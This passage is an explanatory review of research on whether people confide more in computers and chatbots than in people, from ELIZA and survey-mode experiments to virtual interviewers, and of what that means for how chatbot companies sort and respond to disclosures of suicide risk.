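# Self-disclosure to machines and its consequences for AI risk triage

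## What self-disclosure and risk triage mean

People tell AI chatbots about suicidal thoughts, violent urges and drinking, sometimes before telling anyone else. The companies that run the chatbots have to decide which of these conversations call for action. Risk triage means sorting conversations by danger and urgency to decide who gets which response. It depends on reading a user's words correctly, but the same words can mean different things in different places.

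A person may say "I want to die" to a doctor, tick a box saying so on a clinic's form, or type it to a chatbot. The patient talking to a doctor has probably thought about what the doctor might do next, while someone typing to a chatbot may expect nothing to happen. If that makes people more willing to say it, a chatbot will receive the statement from many who would have kept quiet in front of a doctor, and we can't easily tell how much danger those additional people are in. Some may have had a passing thought that hardly seemed worth an appointment, while others may have firm plans and avoid doctors because a doctor would intervene.

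Self-disclosure means telling another party information about oneself, especially information that is sensitive or could bring shame or a penalty. The risks of telling depend on who is listening. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combined an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. It found that people most often turned to AI because they feared that disclosure would burden loved ones, lead to judgement, or set off consequences they could not control, rather than because care was unavailable. These are people's own accounts of their motives, so they cannot show what the same people would have told a doctor.

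Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, as when a man who has six drinks a night tells his doctor he has three. A common explanation for people's candour with machines is that this bias weakens when there is nobody to impress. But what people disclose to a machine is not necessarily more accurate because there is more of it. People also exaggerate, joke, test the software and write fiction, and they may do all of these more with a machine than with a person.

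### From ELIZA to a billion users

People have been observed confiding in computers for about as long as conversational software has existed. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that answered typed sentences by rearranging them. It scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a template for the highest-ranked one, so it could answer "I am" and any phrase after it with "How long have you been" and the same phrase. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In his paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum explained that he gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes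 the therapist has a purpose in asking.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the students and colleagues whom Weizenbaum invited to try ELIZA confessed problems in their lives and relationships, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked. The best-known story is about his secretary, who had watched him build it. In Weizenbaum's 1967 account, she asked to try the program, typed a few sentences while he looked on, and then said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

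The story is thinly documented. In a later telling, broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, it was Weizenbaum who asked her to sit down at the keyboard. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, searched MIT's archives for her name. They think she clearly used ELIZA, but they found that the famous sample conversation, which later writers often attribute to her, exists in several differently worded versions. In another version of the anecdote, she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of every conversation. That version comes from a later writer, Richard Wallace, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, and nothing like it appears in the 1967 and 1976 passages that Berry and Ciston reproduce.

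Even if the story is accurate, it is weak evidence that people tell machines more than they tell other people. Nobody compared what the secretary typed with what she would have told a friend. She was also responding to Weizenbaum reading over her shoulder, and her request would have made as much sense if she had been writing a letter.

When clinicians began using computers to interview patients, studies compared the computers with psychiatrists. *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977) describes 36 men on their first visits to an alcohol clinic, who each answered questions from two psychiatrists and a computer on 72 points about drinking and symptoms. The computer and the psychiatrists agreed quite closely and had similar error rates. In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and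 Roberts had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients in hospital after an episode of deliberate self-harm. In their preliminary findings, the computer predicted suicidality better than the clinician did.

Those programs asked set questions of patients who had already come to a clinic. With a general chatbot, the user decides what to discuss, and there may be no clinician nearby. Chatbots also reach far more people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users.

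### How triage proceeds

The first response is the chatbot's own reply, and in most conversations it is the only one. It can contain a question, encouragement to call a friend, a helpline number or a refusal, and it arrives within seconds with no human involved.

As the chatbot replies, a classifier scores the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its suicide and self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Some classifiers score single messages, but a message that looks harmless on its own can look different in the context of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to catch risk that emerges over time. In either case, someone has to choose a threshold, the score or estimated risk above which a system or a reviewer acts.

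A conversation above the threshold may go to human review. A trained employee reads the flagged passage in context and dismisses it, acts on it, or escalates it for closer assessment. This step exists because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) puts it.

The last step is a response, and the possible responses differ enormously in what they do to the user:

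- Helpline information is the mildest. On Claude's website a banner appears as soon as the classifier flags the conversation, without human review.
- A message to a chosen contact brings in somebody the user knows. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), reviewers look at the case first, and the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without seeing the chat.
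- An account ban cuts the user off from the service.
- A referral is a company's decision to tell the police or another outside party about a user on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* allowed for referring imminent threats to other people, while the company was not, at that time, referring self-harm cases to the police.

A company needs different evidence thresholds for different responses. It can show a banner on weak evidence, because a needless one only irritates the user for a moment. It needs much stronger evidence before it calls anyone, because a needless police visit can do lasting harm, although failing to send the police when they are needed can too.

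### Indicators and outcomes

An indicator is something in a conversation that a reader or a classifier flags as a sign of danger, such as a statement of suicidal intent. An outcome is the harm that triage tries to prevent, such as a suicide attempt or an attack. Chatbot companies can count indicators because the text is on their servers, but they may never learn of outcomes, which happen elsewhere.

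A user can be flagged without being at risk. Anthropic's protocol for Claude flags users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and users working on fiction with suicide as a major theme. The classifier is working as designed when it flags a novelist, who may be perfectly safe. This hardly matters if the flag only brings up a helpline banner, but it would matter a great deal if anyone treated the flag as grounds for a referral. Anthropic says that even outside fiction, users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous".

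People can also be in danger and say little about it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of a safety test called VERA-MH, set risk and disclosure separately, so a simulated user could be in great danger but vague about it. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a communication style (low, moderate or high disclosure). Software then played these users in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The researchers knew each user's level of risk because they had set it themselves, which nobody can do with real people.

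An example with made-up numbers helps define the remaining terms. Over one month, 50 of 1,000 users write something that a careful reader would count as an indicator of suicidal intent. Five of the 1,000 later attempt suicide, four of whom had written an indicator and one of whom had not. A classifier screens what users write for these indicators.

| Group | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
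| Wrote an indicator | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrote no indicator | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 64 | 936 |
| Later attempt suicide (also counted above) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The base rate is the share of people or messages that have an indicator or go on to an outcome, and each use of the term should specify which. Here the base rate is 5% of people for the indicator and 0.5% for the outcome. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It put the share of messages at 0.05%, but used a wider definition that also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Both figures are base rates of indicators, not estimates of how many users attempt suicide.

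Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or classifier flags. This classifier flags 45 of the 50 people who wrote an indicator, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases left unflagged, here 931 of 950, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 45 of 64, or 70%, which is respectable for a classifier that looks for a kind of sentence.

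If we score the same 64 flags against the outcome, sensitivity is 80% (four in five) and specificity is 94%, but positive predictive value falls to about 6% (four in 64). Forty-one of the flags are correct about the user's words, but no attempt follows. The classifier and the users are the same, so the drop comes entirely from changing the question. A company that reported the 70% and let readers take it for the chance that a flagged user is in mortal danger would overstate that chance about elevenfold.

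Two cautions apply to the 6%. Someone who writes about wanting to die but never attempts suicide may still be in misery and glad of help, so a flag with no attempt after it is not necessarily wasted. And if help prevents some attempts, those successes look like false alarms in the data. The one person the classifier missed is a harder problem. That user wrote no indicator, so a better classifier would not have found one. Only more disclosure could have helped, which is the best reason to hope that people really are candid with machines.

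Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing is true. If the classifier gave each of the 64 flagged users a 70% probability of having written an indicator, it would be well calibrated for that group. The same number would be badly calibrated as the probability of a suicide attempt. Lowering the threshold doesn't change calibration. It might catch the five indicators that the classifier missed, but it would also flag more of the 950 people who wrote none. OpenAI describes this trade-off in computer science terms, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

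Severity mix is the proportion of the disclosures a system receives that are mild, serious or immediately dangerous. The 50 indicators in the example might be 40 passing thoughts, eight serious struggles and two emergencies, or 20, 20 and 10. A classifier that detects only whether suicidal language is present would produce the same table in both cases, although the second group needs far more urgent help.

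### What the evidence has to answer

To find out whether people disclose more to machines than to other people, researchers need to compare similar groups answering the same questions. The groups can have different listeners, or the same listener if one group believes it is a machine and the other believes it is a person. Counts of what users type to chatbots cannot answer the question alone, because nobody knows what those users would have told a person.

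If people disclose more to machines than to clinicians, the same statement may predict a different level of risk. If the additional statements come mostly from people at low risk, each statement is a weaker sign of danger than it would be in a clinic, and thresholds taken from clinics will produce too many alarms. If they come from people who hide serious plans from doctors, each statement is a stronger sign of danger, and those thresholds will produce too few. Finding out which is the case requires following people up to see what happens to them.

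*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) points to a tension in products built for emotional closeness. The user has to see the chatbot as a confidant, while the provider processes the same disclosures as training data unless the user opts out. Triage means that reviewers, chosen contacts and sometimes the police could see them too. If people are candid because they think nobody is listening, telling them plainly how triage works could reduce the candour it relies on, but not telling them leaves them confiding under a false belief.

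## Survey and clinical experiments: answers given to computers, on paper and to interviewers

Survey researchers worried about candour long before chatbots existed. They wanted to count abortions, drug users and people at risk of HIV, and they knew that respondents were leaving things out. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, cite comparisons with clinic data suggesting that one large American survey recorded fewer than half of all abortions.

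In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to answer the same sensitive questions in an interview, on paper or on a computer. Because the assignment is random, each group should contain about the same share of drug users. If 20% of one group admit to using drugs and only 10% of another do, the method of asking probably caused the difference. The researchers can tell this without knowing who really uses drugs.

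Replacing an interviewer with a computer both removes a person and adds a machine, while a paper form only removes the person. If people admit as much on paper as on a computer, they are responding to the interviewer's absence rather than to the computer.

### Answering in private

Tourangeau and Smith questioned 339 adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. All the questions appeared on a laptop. For some respondents, an interviewer read them aloud and typed in the answers. Others read the questions and typed their own answers, and the rest did the same while hearing a recording of each question over headphones. The interviewer stayed in the room while respondents typed, but had instructions to do paperwork and not look at the screen.

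| Share who admitted to | Interviewer | Computer | Computer with headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using marijuana | 45% | 58% | 66% |
| Ever using cocaine | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 52% | 65% | 75% |
| Anal sex in the past five years | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Most of these gaps are large, although the cocaine differences could be due to chance. It is surprising that a recorded voice would make so much difference. The voice may help people follow the questions, but the headphone group was also better educated and, in the main round, had separate interviewers. Adjusting for education didn't change the conclusions.

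### Patients and clinicians

Psychiatrists had tried interviewing patients by computer much earlier. In 1973 Greist and colleagues published a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, cite it as evidence that patients liked computer interviews and answered honestly.

In the study by Levine and colleagues, a computer predicted suicidality better than a psychiatrist did, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of candour. The computer went first, so the patients had already answered questions about suicide when the psychiatrist asked. A computer can also make better predictions from the same answers, because it weighs them by a fixed rule and a clinician may not.

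The evidence on alcohol is better. The men in the 1977 alcohol-clinic study reported 30% more drinking to the computer than to medical staff, according to Tourangeau and Smith's review. Waterton and Duffy found a gap of about 35% in a local survey in 1984. In the clinic study, the computer's results closely matched the psychiatrists' across the interview as a whole, so the men may have told the computer about larger amounts of drinking more than about new problems.

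The same review describes two studies related to sexual health. In one, patients at a genitourinary clinic reported the most symptoms to a computer, fewer on paper and the fewest to doctors. In the other, potential blood donors disclosed more HIV risk factors to a computer than to an interviewer, and they rated the computer as more private. When Erdman, Klein and Greist put a standard psychiatric interview on a computer, people found it less embarrassing, but the diagnoses were consistent with those from the ordinary version.

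Weisband and Kiesler found that using a computer changed the answers of medical and psychiatric patients more than those of students or other adults. They suggest that patients feel vulnerable because other people make so many decisions about their lives. This would fit the idea that people confide in chatbots to avoid what a doctor might do. But Weisband and Kiesler acknowledge other possible explanations, since patients may also be poorer and know less about computers.

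### Computers compared with paper

Jobe and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether using a computer itself affects what people disclose. They asked 1,000 women in Chicago the same questions. Each woman either answered an interviewer or answered in private, with her answers recorded on paper or on a laptop. The women reported more when they answered privately, especially about sex. According to Tourangeau and Smith, it made little difference whether those private answers were given on paper or on a computer.

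Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give less consistent results. Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more to a computer than in a face-to-face interview, by 0.62 standard deviations, but only 0.20 more than on paper. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people facing an interviewer did, and more than about 58% of the people with a paper form did. No difference would be 50%. The average effect across all 39 studies was 0.33, but it fell to 0.21 when they removed six unusual studies.

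Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, compared only computers and paper. Two earlier meta-analyses, including one by Richman and colleagues (1999) on personality and social desirability scales, had found small advantages for the computer that were generally not statistically significant. Gnambs and Kaspar instead studied behaviour, using 460 comparisons from 48 samples of about 125,000 people in total, mostly teenagers and young adults. People were 1.19 times as likely to admit to something on a computer as on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar call this an odds ratio, but their formula divides one proportion by the other. If 100 people in 1,000 would admit to something on paper, about 119 would do so on a computer.

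The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, 1.17 for drink, tobacco and drugs, 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for the category labelled "victimisation". Either of the last two could be due to chance. The victimisation category matters most for chatbots because it includes questions about suicide plans and attempts, as well as physical and sexual abuse. A ratio of 1.07 would turn 100 admissions into 107, with a margin of error from about 96 to 120. Neither this meta-analysis nor Weisband and Kiesler's has a separate figure for how much more readily people admit suicidal thoughts to a computer than to an interviewer, which would be the most useful figure for chatbot triage.

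Some individual experiments found much larger effects. In 1998 Turner, Ku and colleagues reported an experiment that randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in the National Survey of Adolescent Males to a computer with headphones or a paper form. Reports of injecting drugs, of sex with someone who injected drugs and of sex with other males were at least three times as common on the computer. POZ's *Say What* put the ratio for sex between males at almost four. Because the experiment compared the computer with a paper form, it could not support *Say What*'s claim that boys are more at ease confessing to a computer than to a person.

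Other explanations could account for at least part of the result. Paper forms are harder for weak readers, as Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) pointed out, so some boys may have misread or skipped questions that were easy to follow through headphones. Few boys do these things, so a few who answered as a joke could also raise the rates considerably.

Gnambs and Kaspar included this survey in their data, and their average for drink, tobacco and drugs was still only 1.17, but they found that computers helped more with the questions people were most reluctant to answer. They measured reluctance by how often teenagers skipped a question, relative to how often they said yes to it. Heroin was near the top of this scale. Suicide plans and attempts were surprisingly near the bottom, just below alcohol, which agrees with the small effect for that group. A recorded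 voice made no difference in their data, unlike in Cook County.

Other reviews found no advantage for computers over paper. *Mode of administration does not cause bias in patient-reported outcome results* (Rutherford, Costa and colleagues, 2015) reached this conclusion from a meta-analysis of patients' reports about their own health. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* found a negligible difference of 0.01 between computers and paper across scales of personality, social desirability and psychopathology. Such scales contain many items that few people would lie about, so computers may help people admit to heroin use but make no difference to their answers to less sensitive questions. However, the psychopathology data came from 16,034 people, and those questions are closer to what people discuss with chatbots than questions about shoplifting are. One randomised study,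 *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, did find less socially desirable answering online than on paper.

Paper can even elicit more disclosure than computers. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, answered questions about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse. Those with paper forms reported more on most of these topics than those at computers. Among the computer users, those sitting very close to other students reported the least. A screen in a crowded computer room may be less private than a sheet of paper. Gnambs and Kaspar's results are consistent with this. In their American data, the predicted ratio was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for those with other test takers around them.

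Privacy from other people therefore explains more of these results than anything about computers. If typing at a screen were enough to make people disclose more, they would also disclose more when the screen connects them to another person. The meta-analysis *Reflecting on Connecting* found that people disclosed less to each other through computers than face to face.

### Whether the effect wore off

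Weisband and Kiesler found that the effect of computers on self-disclosure declined over time, as would be expected if people had confided in computers because the machines were new. The average effect was 0.63 in studies published between 1969 and 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991. In 1992 to 1994 it was significantly lower than in 1987 to 1991. They checked whether researchers had started asking milder questions or studying fewer patients, but those changes did not explain all of the decline.

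They were less sure of the reason. People may have learned that telling a computer something carries risks, though the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults. The software had also changed. Early programs often did not let people go back and correct an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been things people would have deleted if they could.

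In Gnambs and Kaspar's American samples, the predicted ratio of disclosure on computer to disclosure on paper fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005, so there is no steady decline to project forward. They suggest that the novelty faded and that web surveys, which people can fill in alone, later restored some of the effect. This explanation is a guess, and survey year explained only about 13% of the variation between samples. Their newest survey dates from 2010, so the data don't show how people behave now that talking to a computer is routine.

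### Whether the extra admissions are true

Most of these experiments treat higher reporting as more accurate reporting. This is reasonable for drug use, which people have more reason to hide than to invent, but it is less safe where people have a reason to exaggerate.

The number of sexual partners people report can be used to test the assumption. In a closed population, men and women must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners, since every pairing counts once for each sex. In Tourangeau and Smith's study, men reported an average of 8.4 partners over their lifetimes and women 4.8. Presumably the men were adding partners and the women were leaving some out. If answering privately on a computer merely led people to report more of everything, both averages should rise, but if it made people more truthful, the women's average should rise and the men's should fall.

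The results suggest that people answered the computer more truthfully. Women who used the computer without headphones reported 24% more lifetime partners than women who faced an interviewer, and women with headphones reported 66% more. Compared with men who faced an interviewer, men who used the computer reported 10% fewer lifetime partners without headphones and about the same number with them. For the past year, they reported 46% fewer partners without headphones and 25% fewer with them.

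The pattern was not statistically reliable in the whole sample, but it was strong among people who had just read statements critical of casual sex, which may have made them more anxious about how they came across. In that group, the gap between men and women disappeared when they answered privately on a computer. So people can report less when they are more honest, and this may apply to violence too. A young man who exaggerates his fights to impress people might claim fewer in private.

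Where records exist, they are a better check on whether answers are accurate. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about their academic record and compared the answers with the university's files. They randomly assigned each graduate to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Those who used the automated telephone system fell in between. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, the web group hid significantly less about failings such as bad grades than the telephone group.

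This is good evidence that people who admitted to bad grades had really received them, but bad grades are less risky to admit than sexual behaviour or drug use, and the study compared the web with interviewers, not with paper. Gnambs and Kaspar cite two studies on those riskier subjects. Hewett and colleagues found that what people told a computer with headphones about their sexual behaviour predicted actual infections better than what they told an interviewer. Van Griensven and colleagues checked reports of drug use against biological tests and found the computer more accurate than paper, but they did not establish that the difference was more than chance.

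However, Lelkes and colleagues found that people who answered anonymously reported more undesirable behaviour but did so less accurately. Gnambs and Kaspar connect this with a loss of accountability. This worries me less for drug use, where several checks suggest the opposite, than it would for statements that have no consequences for the speaker and that nobody can verify.

Kreuter and colleagues point out that most experiments of this kind have no records to check answers against, so they can't separate a change in people's answers from a change in who takes part. Researchers can look for a suicide attempt in hospital files if the person went to hospital, but there may never be a record of suicidal thoughts. The evidence that the extra things people disclose are true comes from grades, infections and drug tests, so applying it to suicidal thoughts is an extrapolation.

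### From questionnaires to conversation

Survey respondents are all asked about suicide, whereas chatbot users choose the subject themselves. Someone who would tick "yes" on a form may never mention suicide to a chatbot, and someone else may mention it every night. The experiments measure how willing people are to answer a question, so their ratios can't be used to estimate how many more users will volunteer the same information to a chatbot.

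Most of the questions also have short answers, so a count of people who have ever planned suicide combines plans from ten years ago with plans for tonight. Readers can't tell from a higher count whether a larger share of cases are severe. Chatbot users often supply the missing detail in their own words, but these experiments don't show whether their accounts are more or less complete than what they would tell a clinician.

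Telling a chatbot something also has different consequences from answering a survey. Gnambs and Kaspar left out surveys that could link answers to a named person, because earlier research suggested that the computer's advantage depends on anonymity. Many chatbot users have accounts that could identify them.

The survey programs did not respond to what people told them. A chatbot can reply with sympathy or ask a follow-up question, which might encourage people to say more but might also remind them of being judged. Weisband and Kiesler describe an early experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people revealed less to a computer "counsellor" when it appeared as a talking face than when it appeared as text. In an unpublished study by Kiesler and others, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer's presence did. A machine can apparently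 have some human features without losing its advantage over an interviewer, but a talking face may remove that advantage.

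## Laboratory experiments with virtual interviewers and chatbots

A virtual interviewer is an on-screen character, run by software or secretly by a person, that asks questions and reacts to the answers. Unlike laptops and paper forms, it lets researchers keep the listener exactly the same and change only the framing, which is whether they tell participants that the listener is a machine or a person, regardless of which is true. If people open up more to the supposed machine, their beliefs must be the reason.

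### Ellie and the person in the other room

The best-known experiment of this kind used Ellie, a virtual character built by the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies to screen people for depression and similar problems. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, presented results, and a journal article led by Lucas added more the same year. The participants were 239 adults recruited through Craigslist. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where they came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with cheerful topics to lift the mood. It also nodded, smiled and offered remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that".

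The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran Ellie. They told the others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose Ellie's replies from a set of recordings. Separately, they varied whether software or a hidden operator actually ran Ellie. The operator was not supposed to know what the participant believed. A participant could therefore think they were talking to software while a person chose every question, or the other way round. This design separates two explanations that ordinary comparisons confound. If people open up because the interviewer is skilful, the real controller should matter, but if they open up because they think nobody is there, only what they were told should matter.

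The main analysis included about 60% of the participants. The researchers dropped 21 sessions in which the operator had learned the framing, nine in which the software failed, and everyone (about 64 people, by subtraction) who answered wrongly when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie. That is a lot of people to lose after random assignment. Participants who believed the story that a human controlled Ellie may have been more trusting, or more easily unsettled, than those who didn't, so the two remaining groups could have differed in more than what they had been told.

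Among the people who remained, those who thought they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged during the interview (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to control how one comes across (56.3 against 59.8). The impression management questionnaire detects flattering self-descriptions, so it is harder to fake than a direct question about honesty. Whether a human or software actually ran Ellie had no effect on either score. People found Ellie easier to use when a human operated it, probably because the software made more mistakes, but the mistakes did not make them more guarded.

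Neither difference is firmly established. The result for impression management is at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The conference paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.39. With the smaller effect, the average person who believed software controlled the interviewer was less afraid than about 65% of those who believed a human operator did.

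Questionnaires record how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. The journal article also examined behaviour. The university's announcement, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), reports that video analysis found more intense signs of sadness on participants' faces when they thought only a computer was present. Ellie had asked them questions such as "What's something you feel guilty about?" *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of this work that participants who believed only a computer was present were also rated as more willing to disclose. A sad face is harder to produce on request than a questionnaire answer, so these two results make the case stronger than the fear scores do alone.

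Participants who were told that a person was controlling Ellie were also told that this stranger was watching them live. One of them complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment therefore shows how an unseen audience affects people, which fits the survey evidence that privacy from others matters more than the computer itself. It doesn't show that participants would have told Ellie more than a counsellor they had chosen and trusted. Both groups also had an audience later, when a researcher analysed the videos.

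### Soldiers and their records

American soldiers returning from a deployment fill in an official health assessment that goes into their military record, and many worry that admitting symptoms will lose them a posting or a security clearance. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested a virtual interviewer in this setting, where honest answers could harm a soldier's career. The interviewer worked the assessment's three questions about post-traumatic stress into a longer conversation. These covered unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being jumpy or on guard.

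In the first study, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan answered these questions on the official form, on an anonymous version and in conversation with the character. Technical failures left 24 for analysis. These 24 reported a total of six symptoms on the official form, eight on the anonymous one and 19 to the character. The differences between the character and each form were statistically significant. But the questions differed. The forms required a yes or no about the past month, whereas the character asked open-ended "Can you tell me about" questions, and two coders then decided whether each answer amounted to a yes.

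In the second study, 126 current and former service members answered questions that this time were identically worded, first on an anonymous form and then when the character asked them. They reported an average of 1.21 symptoms out of three to the character and 1.05 on the form, or roughly one more symptom for every six people. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the result only approached statistical significance. Lucas and colleagues count it as support for their hypothesis, which is generous, though the difference became significant when they adjusted for how severe people's symptoms were on a standard checklist.

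The whole effect came from people with milder symptoms. Those in the lower half of the checklist reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 with the character, while the upper half barely differed, at 1.95 and 1.92. If the checklist is accurate, the character mainly drew extra reports from people who weren't very ill. Lucas and colleagues suggest that some of these people had hidden their symptoms on the checklist too, and that the character found cases the paperwork had missed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how seriously to take the additional reports.

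The apparent increase in disclosure may also have more mundane explanations. People who report almost nothing on a form can hardly report less in conversation, so any noise in how coders read their answers will look like extra disclosure. Everyone also filled in the anonymous form first, which gave them time to remember things before the character asked. Neither study included a human interviewer, so the results don't directly show whether soldiers would rather talk to a character than a doctor.

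### Characters compared with real interviewers

Comparisons with real interviewers are harder to interpret, because a person and a virtual character differ in many ways. Lucas and colleagues report that Pickard and colleagues (2016) found people more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual interviewer than to its human counterpart. Comfort is a measure of willingness to disclose, and people who feel comfortable may still hold something back.

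In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) gave 55 Japanese university students two full psychiatric interviews in random order, one with a female on-screen character and one with a male clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. The students told the psychologist more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social phobia, and described these problems to him in greater detail. They reported alcohol problems about equally to both. Four students described more severe eating problems to the character than to the psychologist.

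Some of these differences probably have nothing to do with machines. The psychologist's interview covered people's whole lives, while the character asked mostly about current symptoms, so he had more chances to hear about past depression. The students with eating problems may have preferred to discuss menstruation and body shape with a woman, even a simulated one. Still, the psychologist's lead on mood and anxiety is a useful corrective to the Ellie experiment. A good clinician listens, follows up and seems to understand, but that experiment compared a character that participants believed was automated only with one they believed a stranger was controlling.

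Earlier studies that Yokotani and colleagues cite were more favourable to machines. People reported binge drug use, prostitution and unprotected sex more often to text-based programs than to face-to-face interviewers, and disclosed more alcohol abuse and low mood to an automated voice than to an expert on the telephone.

### When the supposed machine has no advantage

Ho, Hancock and Miner reversed the Ellie design in an experiment published in 2018. As Ho recounts in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, every participant chatted online with a real person, but the researchers told some of them that the partner was a chatbot. They used people because chatbots at the time could not respond well to emotional disclosures. Participants talked either about a worry and how they felt about it, or about their schedule for the day. Those who discussed their feelings felt better,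 more optimistic and more understood afterward, whether they thought they had talked to a person or a chatbot. They also disclosed just as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot.

*Replika in the Metaverse* reports a sample of 98 people. If the label had changed disclosure by as much as it changed fear in the Ellie experiment, a study of this size would have missed the difference about half the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a modest one.

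*Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment by Croes and colleagues that is harder to dismiss on those grounds. With 286 participants, it had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Participants talked to either a human or a chatbot, in a more empathetic or less empathetic version, and then rated the intimacy of their own disclosures. They feared judgement less from the chatbot and trusted the human more, but their intimacy ratings did not differ between the two.

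Other experiments found that people disclose more to humans. In earlier work, Laban found that people tend to tell a human partner more than an artificial one at a first meeting. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calling a chatbot human was enough to produce this difference. Each participant talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more to Sam, and found Sam more comforting. But their messages to Chatbot D12 were more emotional, and they rated it friendlier.

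Only 22 people took part, and the questions were mild, covering work, health, social life and personal goals. Few participants had much to hide, so they had little to gain from a listener that couldn't judge them. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that most of them suspected both partners were chatbots. Laban takes this to mean that a human name is enough to bring out social habits, even in people who aren't fooled. Participants may instead have guessed what the researchers wanted.

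Alsaad and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about a highly stigmatised symptom: "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants imagined meeting a doctor face to face, or saw the same conversation as a chat with either a doctor or a medical chatbot. Their average willingness to disclose was highest in person (4.78), lower with a doctor by chat (4.23) and lowest with the chatbot (3.85). The chatbot also did not make them feel less inhibited.

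Alsaad and colleagues conclude that distrust outweighs any feeling of safety when the stakes are high. However, the gap between the two chat conditions could be due to chance, and many people seem to have missed the difference between them. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine, people who saw the human doctor's chat averaged 5.12, not far below the 5.92 average for those who saw the chatbot's. Perhaps a chat with a doctor on a phone screen looks much like a chat with software. The firmer finding is that people would rather discuss hallucinations in person than by typing, though participants only imagined the conversation. Someone who really hears voices might feel differently about telling a doctor who can act on it.

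### Chatbots that remember

More recent experiments with language models often compare one chatbot with another, without a human listener. They can't show whether people tell machines more than they tell other people, but they help explain what makes people comfortable with a machine.

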